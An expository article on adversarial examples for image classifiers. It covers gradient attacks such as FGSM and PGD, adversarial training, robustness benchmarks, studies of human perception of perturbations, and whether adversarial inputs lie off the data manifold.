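# Adversarial Examples as Out-of-Distribution Failures

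## What adversarial examples are and how networks are trained against them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, while the correct answer stays the same. In the standard case, the input is a photograph, and the alteration shifts each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. A neural network that labelled the original correctly gives the altered copy a different label, often with high confidence. A decade of attempts has not fixed the problem. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that neural networks are still "nowhere near as robust as human vision".

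One possible explanation for these errors is that adversarial examples are out of distribution. A network learns from samples of some probability distribution, and an adversarial example comes from somewhere else, so the network may fail for the same reason that a model trained on daytime photographs fails at night. "Out of distribution" can mean that a different process produced the input, or that the input is very improbable under the distribution the training data came from. An altered photograph fits the first sense by construction, but whether it also fits the second is an empirical question.

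### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane. Each photograph x is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), scaled to run from 0 to 1. The network turns these numbers into ten scores, one per class, called logits. The class with the highest logit is the output. A function called softmax converts the logits z into probabilities:

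pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the label it outputs. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the top logit to 5 increases confidence to about 98%. The formula for these probabilities uses only the gaps between logits and includes no measure of whether the input resembles anything in the training data.

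Training needs a measure of error, the loss, written L(θ, x, y) for a network with weights θ, an input x and a correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to y. It is zero when that probability is 100% and grows without limit as the probability nears zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a list of slopes, one per weight, and training repeatedly uses it to adjust the weights slightly to reduce the loss, while the images stay fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes these slopes, can just as easily compute the gradient with respect to the input, which has one slope per pixel value. An attacker can use this gradient to change the image while keeping the weights fixed.

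Ordinary training reduces a network's average loss over the training distribution D, the probability distribution that the training inputs and labels came from. Engineers then use new samples from D to measure clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. High clean accuracy predicts good performance later only if later inputs also come from D.

### The discovery

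Security researchers had reason to doubt that assumption early, because spammers and malware writers change their inputs to get past filters. In 2013, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, gave a general method for evading any classifier with a usable gradient, including neural networks. Earlier work had mostly handled linear classifiers. The method starts from a malicious file and follows the gradient to lower the classifier's "malicious" score. If the altered version gets more than a set distance from the original, a projection step moves it back to the edge of the permitted region.

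They tried this on a detector of malicious PDF files that counted keywords. An attacker cannot easily delete content from a PDF without breaking it, so the attack could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to fool a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. The same method turned a handwritten 3 into an image that the classifier read as a 7, although it only weakly resembled one.

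Later that year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same weakness in the deep networks that had just begun to dominate image recognition. Their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the name "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change to a photograph that would produce a chosen wrong label, and the changes they found were often invisible. In their best-known illustration, one network labelled slightly altered photographs of unrelated things all as "ostrich".

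The best-known adversarial example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then added a faint pattern that looks like coloured static. The image still looked like the same panda to a person, but the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

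### How large a change the attacker may make

"Small" needs a definition, and the field mostly uses norms, which are ways of measuring the length of a list of numbers. Write δ for the perturbation, the list of changes to the pixel values. Two norms dominate:

- The L2 norm is ordinary distance: square every change, add the squares, take the root.
- The L∞ norm is the largest single change in the list, whatever the others are.

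The perturbation budget ε is the largest allowed change to an input, measured in a stated norm. The most common setting for CIFAR-10 is an L∞ budget of 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so under this budget each value can move up or down by at most eight levels, about 3% of the range. The permitted inputs form a 3,072-dimensional box around the original image.

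The usual L2 limit on the same images is 0.5, and it allows different changes than the L∞ limit does. Changing all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 satisfies the L∞ limit but gives an L2 length of about 1.74, far over 0.5. An L2 attacker can shift a single value by half its range, which the L∞ limit forbids.

The norm and the budget together define the threat model, the set of changes that researchers assume an attacker can make. Benchmarks usually also use the white-box setting, in which the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights.

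### Two attacks

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced along with the panda, takes a single step. The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss for the correct label and uses backpropagation to get the slope of the loss at each pixel value. The attacker then throws away the size of each slope, keeps its sign and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

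x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, this would be the most damaging point in the box. The method's inventors argued that networks are close enough to linear for it to work. For the panda, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used a larger budget of 0.25, and one network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

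A single step is cheap, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that its inventors designed it for speed and never meant it to find the smallest or most harmful change. Real loss surfaces curve, so the slope at the original image can be a poor guide to the far corner of the box. Kurakin and colleagues had already refined the method by taking several smaller steps and clipping the result to the budget. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, follows the same idea and has become the field's workhorse. (It climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the better word.)

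1. Start from a random point x⁰ inside the box around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point xᵗ, and move every value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the box: any value that has gone more than ε from the original returns to the limit. Values must also stay between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

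In one line, with Π for the projection:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

For example, if a colour value is 100 on the 0–255 scale and the budget is 8, the value may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103, the step is 2 and the slope stays positive, it moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. The other 3,071 values change at the same time, and each new gradient depends on all of them.

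PGD can get stuck on a local peak of the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, checked how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many distinct peaks with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture is empirical, and later attacks have beaten plain PGD on many models.

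### Transfer

An adversarial example made for one model often causes errors in another, a tendency called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues observed it between networks with different architectures and between networks trained on separate portions of the data. Biggio and colleagues had already used a similar effect against the PDF detector. Assuming an attacker who could not see inside the detector, they trained a stand-in on 100 files the detector had labelled, then made files to fool the stand-in. These files got past the real detector almost as often as files made with full knowledge of it.

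Because adversarial examples transfer between networks, keeping a model's weights secret is weak protection against them. Transfer also constrains theories about what causes adversarial examples. If they came from accidents in one network's weights, we would have little reason to expect a second network to make errors on the same inputs.

### Training on adversarial examples

The obvious remedy is to train the network on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the ordinary loss with the loss on fast-gradient-sign examples, which they regenerated continually against the current weights. On MNIST, this reduced the error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of the adversarial digits, because random changes mostly cancel one another out and rarely produce the combinations that cause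 errors.

Mądry and colleagues turned this remedy into a precise objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause in the current network with a perturbation within the budget. Training looks for weights that minimize the average of this loss over the training distribution, written E. If the inner maximum were close to zero for every image, no permitted perturbation could make the network err, whatever algorithm the attacker used.

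Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so PGD stands in for it. In the CIFAR-10 recipe of Mądry and colleagues, one training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Freeze the weights. For each image, pick a random start in its box and run seven PGD steps of size 2, with a budget of 8.
3. Replace every image by its attacked version and keep the original label.
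4. Compute the loss on the attacked batch and its gradient with respect to the weights.
5. Move the weights a short way downhill, discard the attacked images and draw the next batch.

Each of the seven PGD steps needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so one such update takes roughly eight times as much computation as an ordinary one. Discarding the attacked images also matters, because the update changes the weights and the next attack must target the updated network.

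The worst perturbation changes as soon as the weights do, and the gradient in step 4 doesn't account for that change, so it is not obvious that step 5 helps. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that for smooth functions, following the gradient at the worst-case input does lower the worst-case loss. Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because their loss has kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues nonetheless saw the adversarial loss fall steadily throughout training.

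The success of adversarial training depends a great deal on the quality of the inner attack, and also on the size of the network. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" found that a network trained with the fast gradient sign method at a large budget learned to handle that method's narrow family of perturbations but showed no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes output the same class for every image.

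Their large CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. Transferred attacks reduced accuracy less, to 64.2% for seven-step PGD examples made on an independently trained copy and 86.0% for examples made on a copy without adversarial training. These were strong results at the time; a network without any such defence typically scores close to zero under a white-box attack.

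### Measuring robustness

The drop from 56.1% to 45.8% came from a better attack on the same network. It shows the central difficulty in measuring robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every allowed change. One successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Attacks therefore give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing the exact value is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Certification methods can prove lower bounds, but these are often well below the true value.

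Many defences have seemed more robust than they were because they were tested with weak attacks. One cause of this weakness is the loss function. When a network gives the correct label a probability extremely close to 100%, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant has this effect without changing any predictions. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) showed that dividing the logits of a published CIFAR-10 defence by a constant was enough to make an ineffective PGD attack work.

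Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence without manual tuning, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other using a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves the image across the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients.

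Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models with deterministic defences. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. One defence fell from a reported 31.4% to zero, though testing it with only the cross-entropy version of PGD would have given 89.5%. Adversarial training held up far better. The robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.0% to 44.0%.

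RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It fixes the budgets (8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet's larger photographs) and excludes designs that tend to defeat attacks without making the network more robust, such as classifiers with zero gradients or random components. It also raises a warning when Square Attack succeeds noticeably more often than the gradient-based attacks, a sign that the gradients are misleading. Croce and colleagues describe one such case, a model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered the figure to 18.5%, and thirty restarts of Square Attack lowered it to 7.4%. AutoAttack's numbers are therefore also upper bounds on robust accuracy, although they seem to be tight for most conventionally built networks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best CIFAR-10 entry under the L∞ budget has 93.6% clean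 and 75.28% robust accuracy.

Attack algorithms and leaderboards do not explain why shifting pixel values by eight levels out of 255 can turn a confident right answer into a confident wrong one. They also don't show how much adversarial training covers. The min-max objective concerns one box around each image, and an attacker may step outside the box or exploit a feature that no training image contained. A further question is how training on attacked images changes what the network learns. An optimiser generates every attacked batch against one particular network, so the batch differs systematically from the photographs that the network will meet in use.

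## What counts as an imperceptible change

Papers on adversarial examples often call the perturbations "imperceptible", which can mean three things: the change is small in a norm, people don't notice it, or it leaves the correct label unchanged. Only the third is part of the definition of an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar et al., 2018) points out that a perturbation everybody can see still makes an adversarial example if it causes a mistake. Attack algorithms usually control only the norm, because a computer can calculate it. Researchers usually set a low limit on the norm and assume that the other two properties follow.

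### How the three properties come apart

Shifting a whole photograph one pixel to the right can change some values from 0 to 255 where a black area meets a white one, so the L∞ length of the change can be about 32 times the usual budget of 8/255. People mostly miss such shifts. Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, showed 30 people pairs of 256 × 256 images side by side and asked whether the two were the same. They answered yes for 80.7% of pairs with a one-pixel shift and 93.3% of identical pairs, even though they knew to look for shifts. Networks can be more fragile. Ghildyal and Liu cite an experiment by Azulay and Weiss in which a one-pixel shift changed a classifier's top label for 30% of 1,000 photographs.

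A change can also be large and obvious without changing the image's correct label. Elsayed and colleagues used perturbations of 32 levels out of 255, which are plainly visible on a screen, but a person with time to look at a perturbed image of a cat still sees a cat.

A change to a handwritten digit can stay within the budget and still be visible and alter the label. On MNIST, researchers commonly let each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, edited digits by hand within this limit. For 26% of the edited digits, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new digit.

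A change that people don't notice almost never alters an image's label, because people supply the labels. The exception is an image that is already ambiguous. A long series of invisible steps can turn a 3 into a 5, and one of those steps must change the label.

Even changes within the standard budgets are not reliably invisible. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to judge 50 bird photographs each as perturbed or unperturbed. Participants almost always missed changes of 1/255, spotted changes of 4/255 more than half the time, and spotted changes of 8/255 over 80% of the time. Four-fifths of the images were perturbed, so answering "perturbed" every time would also have scored 80%, but that strategy would also have caught the 1/255 changes. The participants had seen examples beforehand, and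 the photographs were much larger than CIFAR-10's, so 8/255 may be harder to spot in ordinary use.

### Whether the perturbations affect people

Salvatore and colleagues express the common view that the perturbations that fool neural networks do not fool humans. Elsayed and colleagues tested this view. Nobody can compute a gradient through a person's brain, so they built each perturbation against ten networks at once and relied on it transferring to people. They also gave each network an extra layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does.

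Thirty-eight people saw photographs for 63 to 71 milliseconds, each followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". Some photographs were clean, some had an adversarial perturbation, and some had the same perturbation flipped upside down as a control. Flipping keeps the amount of noise the same but breaks its alignment with the picture. In the cat-and-dog sessions, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the perturbed photographs than on the clean ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate on the perturbed photographs than on the controls.

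In other trials neither answer was right. People might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They picked the targeted class more than half the time. This is better evidence than the drop in accuracy, because mere damage to a picture wouldn't favour one wrong answer over the other.

These results came from rushed viewing and large perturbations. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used perturbation budgets of 2 to 16 levels. They showed people two altered copies of one photograph and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. In one version, with 389 participants, one copy was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The researchers asked for the more cat-like copy in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like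 copy in others. The answers shifted with the question, so people weren't simply picking the cleaner copy.

The perturbations had a small but real effect on people's choices. At a budget of 2 levels, people's choices matched the perturbation on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that had played no part in making the perturbations matched it on 85.3%. The human bias grew with the budget but averaged only about six percentage points across all four budgets. When people only had to name a single image, they made few errors even at 16 levels.

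Results like these depend a good deal on the task. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people could anticipate the labels machines give to adversarial images, including ones that look like television static. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found the agreement weak and attributed much of it to educated guesses from features such as colour. Agreement fell to near chance when they controlled for the choice of images and answer options. The paired design of Veerabadran and colleagues partly avoids this objection, because both copies share the colours and shapes of the same photograph.

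So perturbations made to fool networks rarely change what people call an object when they have time to look, but they are not meaningless noise to people. It is unknown how people would fare against perturbations optimised for human vision. Elsayed and colleagues leave open the possibility that unhurried people are also highly vulnerable, and that attacks made on networks don't transfer to them.

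Adversarial training does not necessarily bring a network's categories closer to ours. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that two adversarially trained classifiers confidently labeled differently, for example one as "lion" and the other as "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to have it disagree with another classifier. On the same pictures, the majority choice of the other participants matched people's choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

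The average near 50% follows from the design, because exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with whichever label a person picks. The finding is that none of the four classifiers agreed with people more than the others did. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which had no role in making the pictures, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, and participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures weren't small perturbations of photographs, so they don't show whether people are immune to such perturbations. They do suggest that a classifier can be stable within a norm budget and still categorize images differently from people.

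### Small changes that alter the label

In the panda example, the network is too sensitive, because its answer changes even though the picture still shows a panda. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, drew attention to the opposite error, in which the content changes but the answer doesn't. They built a classifier that can also run backwards. Its last layer contains the logits and many other values that aren't used to choose the label. They combined the logits from one image with the other values from a second image and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the first image's probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A gradient-based attack had much the same effect on a standard network.

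These changes had no size limit, and without one the attack can become trivial. Tramèr and colleagues note that, given a picture of an 8, any other digit that the network misreads as an 8 would count as an attack. More surprisingly, Jacobsen (2019) reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that label-changing examples also exist within the norm budget, and that classifiers trained for norm robustness are more vulnerable to them than undefended ones.

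Tramèr and colleagues explain why guarding against one error can worsen the other. For an image x, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different correct label. Norms are poor measures of how much a change affects an image's meaning, so some changes larger than ε* do not change the correct label.

- If the training budget is at or below ε*, the network may still err on those larger, harmless changes.
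- If the budget is above ε*, the permitted region contains images of another class, and training pushes the network to give them x's label.

Unless the norm reflects which changes alter the correct label, any budget will allow some changes that alter it or exclude some that don't. In one illustration, a change with an L2 length of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A network should respond to the pineapple and ignore the noise, but any L2 budget allows both changes or neither.

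The experiment used MNIST. For each of 100 digits, an algorithm found a nearby digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to look more like it within the perturbation budget. Forty people labelled the results. At a budget of 0.4, their labels differed from the original ones for 37% of the algorithm's images and 88% of a set that one of the researchers drew by hand.

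They then tested a classifier mathematically proven to be at least 87% accurate under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. It gave 96% of the automated images their original label, but matched the human labels on only 63% of them and on 12% of the hand-drawn images. The proof is correct, but its definition of accuracy uses the original label even after the digit has changed.

An undefended network did better than the robust ones on automatically generated images whose label had changed within a budget of 0.3. It agreed with people on 33% of them, while a network trained with PGD at that budget agreed on none. The set is small, since only about a fifth of the attempts succeeded, but agreement with people fell consistently as the training budget grew.

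An image can also be altered until it no longer shows its labelled object or any other. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered CIFAR-10 images heavily while keeping the network's original answer at almost 100% confidence. A second network, used as a substitute for a human viewer, recognised only 48.5% of the most altered images. The human pilot had only five participants, so the difference between human and network recognition is still poorly measured. Adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success.

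### Measuring distance closer to the way people see it

If norms are the problem, a better measure of distance might help. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, start from an ideal "true perceptual distance", meaning how different two images look to people. Since nobody can compute that, they substitute LPIPS, a measure that compares how a neural network responds to the two images. It takes the activations at every layer, rescales them so that no layer dominates through sheer size, and joins them into one long list φ(x). The distance is then

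d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

One study compared LPIPS distance with human judgement by showing online workers two images in succession, for one second each, and asking whether the images were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference. The correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so agreement on individual images could be lower.

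They then ran adversarial training with an LPIPS limit in place of a norm. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the network classified 32.5% of images correctly under all five of their other attack types, including warping and recolouring, none of which it had trained on. The figure was 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L∞ training. Accuracy on clean images fell to 72.6%, compared with 81.7% for L∞ training and 89.1% for ordinary training. A strong attack within the LPIPS limit still cut the network's accuracy to 2.4%.

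A neural network computes LPIPS, and *R-LPIPS* (2023) notes that such measures inherit the network's sensitivity to adversarial perturbations. *E-LPIPS* (2019) shows that wildly different images can have a small LPIPS distance between them, and that a visually tiny change can produce an enormous distance. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023), invisible perturbations change which of two images a measure rates as closer to a reference, without changing people's judgments. Ghildyal and Liu found that even a one-pixel shift reversed 2.8% of LPIPS's comparisons on full-size images, not much better than the 3.6% for plain L2 distance.

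Tramèr and colleagues conclude that building a distance measure that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself. With such a measure, anyone could classify a new image perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example.

### Mislabelled training examples

Adversarial training copies the original label onto every attacked image. If the perturbation has turned a 3 into a 5, the network receives a picture of a 5 with the label "3" and learns to give the wrong answer.

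These errors are unlikely to be random. The inner attack searches for the highest loss, and an accurate network should have a high loss on an image that really looks like another class. So if the perturbation budget is large enough to change the correct label of some images, the attack will probably find more of these changes as the network improves.

How often this happens depends on the budget. The MNIST limit of 0.3 is about 77 levels out of 255, far more than the 8 levels usual for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25 levels reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10, and 16 levels could make a photograph of a cat look like a shower-curtain print. At 8 levels most labels probably remain correct, though Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) found some attacked images within that budget that also fool people.

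Tramèr and colleagues tried to reduce the damage by adding small rotations and shifts to the attack used in training. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network. Robustness tests that keep the original label have the same fault as the training data. If an alteration turns a "3" into a "5", they still score "3" as correct and count a network that answers "5" as fooled.

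## Whether adversarial examples lie outside the training distribution

The argument for treating adversarial errors as out-of-distribution failures has three steps:

1. A high test score gives reason to trust a network only on inputs from the distribution that the training data came from.
2. Adversarial examples do not come from that distribution.
3. So a network's errors on adversarial examples are out-of-distribution failures, and its test score gave no assurance against them.

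In *AI Alignment*, a survey of research on making AI systems act as people intend, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) class adversarial errors as a distribution-shift failure. They attribute the errors "partly" to a mismatch between training inputs, which were not designed to cause errors, and test inputs, which may be. On their account, adversarial training helps because it expands the training distribution to include inputs designed to cause errors.

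### Two meanings of "out of distribution"

Whether step 2 is true depends on which meaning it uses.

Step 2 is true by definition in the process sense, which concerns how an input came about, even if the attacker alters nothing. Suppose an attacker looks through thousands of ordinary test photographs and submits only those that the network gets wrong. The photographs are all natural, but an accurate network would almost never get all of a large random sample wrong.

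The point sense concerns where the input lies. A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, and almost every point in that space looks like static. Photographs are thought to lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold, because they vary in fewer ways (the object, its pose, the lighting) than they have pixels. An adversarial example is off-manifold if it has left this surface and on-manifold if it has moved along it, as a photograph would if the object were turned slightly.

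Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, think that "out-of-distribution" applies poorly to individual images and ask only whether an image is on the manifold. Their results also show that a change of distribution need not cause errors. They trained each network on drawings of curves from one of two generators, and it scored above 97% on curves from the other. So even if step 2 is true, we still need to explain why this particular departure from the training data causes so many errors.

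### Density models and detectors

One way to test the point sense is to train a model that estimates how probable an image is. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each colour value from the values before it and multiplies the predictions together:

p(x) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The PixelCNN was trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, without any information about the attacks or the classifier. The test counts how many training images the PixelCNN rates no more probable than the new image. If there are T such images out of N, the p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1). For example, an image rated at least as probable as only 500 of 50,000 training images gets a p-value of about 0.01.

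The p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for images from the training distribution. The p-values of adversarial images were unevenly spread for all four attacks tried at a budget of 8 levels out of 255. Song and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples fool classifiers mainly through covariate shift, a change in the inputs while the rule connecting inputs to labels stays the same. They compared this to training a network on MNIST digits and testing it on photographs of house numbers.

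Song and colleagues' own control experiment weakens this conclusion by showing that low probability alone doesn't make these networks fail. Random noise within the same perturbation budget also made images improbable, but the classifier still got 87% of the noisy images right, compared with 92% of clean ones. An iterative attack similar to PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to a bias that many neural networks share.

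They also built a defence, PixelDefend, which replaces an image with a more probable one nearby before passing it to the classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an attack that approximates the defence's gradients and cuts the accuracy of a PixelDefend-protected classifier to 9%.

Detectors have done no better against attackers who know about them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods from seven papers and defeated them all. Several of the methods depended on supposed differences between the distributions of natural and adversarial images:

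- **Unusual directions.** On MNIST, adversarial digits vary more than natural ones along directions that natural digits hardly use. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in MNIST and slightly above zero after an attack. On CIFAR-10 they found no such difference.
- **Density in the network's last hidden layer.** This detector compares an image's activations with those of training images that have the label the network gave it. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image scored as more typical than the original 80% of the time.
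- **A two-sample test.** This statistical test checks whether two sets of images come from the same distribution. On CIFAR-10, it failed to separate natural from adversarial images even with 10,000 of them.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence against the point sense than it appears. The detector compares the adversarial image with examples of the wrong class, and the attack was designed to make the network's output resemble its output for that class. An image can have typical activations in the network's last layer and still be improbable as a set of pixels. The two-sample test also approximates a test that requires too much computation to run, and a PixelCNN may detect differences that the approximation misses.

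Attacks tailored to each detector are a bigger problem. One detector trained the network with an extra class for adversarial examples. It caught 98.5% of new adversarial digits when the attacker ignored it, but every attack succeeded when the attacker included it in the attack's objective. The average perturbation grew by only 10%. The most resistant detector ran the network repeatedly with some units switched off at random and looked for disagreement among its outputs. Evading it on CIFAR-10 took perturbations about five times larger, which were still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from ordinary images.

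This means that the statistical traces left by one attack may be absent from the next. It doesn't prove that adversarial examples lie on the manifold, because a detector can fail through a poor estimate of where the manifold is. *GeoDetect* (2026) still finds such traces in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It reports that attacks push CLIP's internal representations of images into directions that are rare for clean images.

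### Images with a known manifold

Nobody knows the true distribution of natural photographs, so any estimate of their density could be wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing a generator for artificial images, which lets them check directly whether an attack has left the data manifold.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, generated images of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, shears, scalings and rotations. They attacked a classifier with PGD, then searched for the image closest to each adversarial example among those the generator could produce with the same letter and font. This was almost always the original image, so the perturbation had moved it away from the manifold of possible generated images at nearly a right angle. They found the same pattern on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters,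 using a rough approximation of its manifold.

The high dimension of the image space makes that result less surprising. For one letter in one font, the transformations trace out a six-dimensional manifold in a 784-dimensional space. A random direction has, on average, less than 1% of its squared length along that manifold. Random noise therefore also leaves the manifold at nearly a right angle, which fits the finding that noise makes an image improbable without necessarily fooling the network.

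Stutz and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples on the manifold. Let z be the settings from which the generator, dec, produces an image. Their attack changes the settings by ζ and leaves the generator to draw the result:

max over ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η of L(θ, dec(z + ζ), y)

A new image counts as adversarial only if its original label is still more likely to be correct than any other. Such images exist, though they were harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The changes were recognisable ones, such as a letter at a slightly different angle or a handwritten 8 without its tail.

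As Stutz and colleagues increased the training set from 250 images to 40,000, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. Ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before, unless the network had adversarial training. They concluded that on-manifold errors are ordinary generalisation errors that an attacker has deliberately searched for. The evidence is clearest for the artificial letters. For EMNIST and other real data sets, they approximated the manifold with a learned generator, which probably produced some images off the true manifold.

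It can also be hard to tell whether an adversarial example is on or off the manifold. *NatADiff* (2025) describes adversarial images made with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. In a classifier's feature space, these images cluster between natural images of the true class and those of the attacker's target class.

Kindermans and Staats ran the most direct test of the off-manifold explanation. Their Squiggles data set consists of 60 × 60 drawings of a curve, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program computes the correct label from the curve's coordinates, so they could relabel any image after moving it along the manifold. They trained a standard image network on about 66 million drawings without repeating any, and it reached 98.75% test accuracy.

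| Network | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 98.75% |
| Ordinary training | Pixels, L2 budget 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Ordinary training | Along the manifold, most effective size | 94.8% |
| Training with random noise | Pixels, L2 budget 0.15 | 92.84% |

An attack on the pixels ruined the network's accuracy, while the most effective attack along the manifold lowered it by only about four percentage points. For the last row of the table, the researchers added random noise to the training images, which in effect thickens the manifold. The noise had a typical L2 length of 4.8, so a perturbation of length 0.15 stayed well inside the thickened region. Kindermans and Staats calculate that leaving the manifold accounted for 92% of the successful attacks.

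The errors also differed in how hard the drawings were. For each drawing, the paper estimated how far the generator's settings had to move before the correct label changed. About 6% of all drawings were within the smallest distance tested, compared with 53% of the drawings the network got wrong without any attack. Drawings this close to a label change were hard cases, such as curves that barely touch. Pixel attacks on the ordinary network caused errors on both easy and hard drawings. After training with noise, the remaining errors were mostly on hard drawings, so the paper calls them "excusable".

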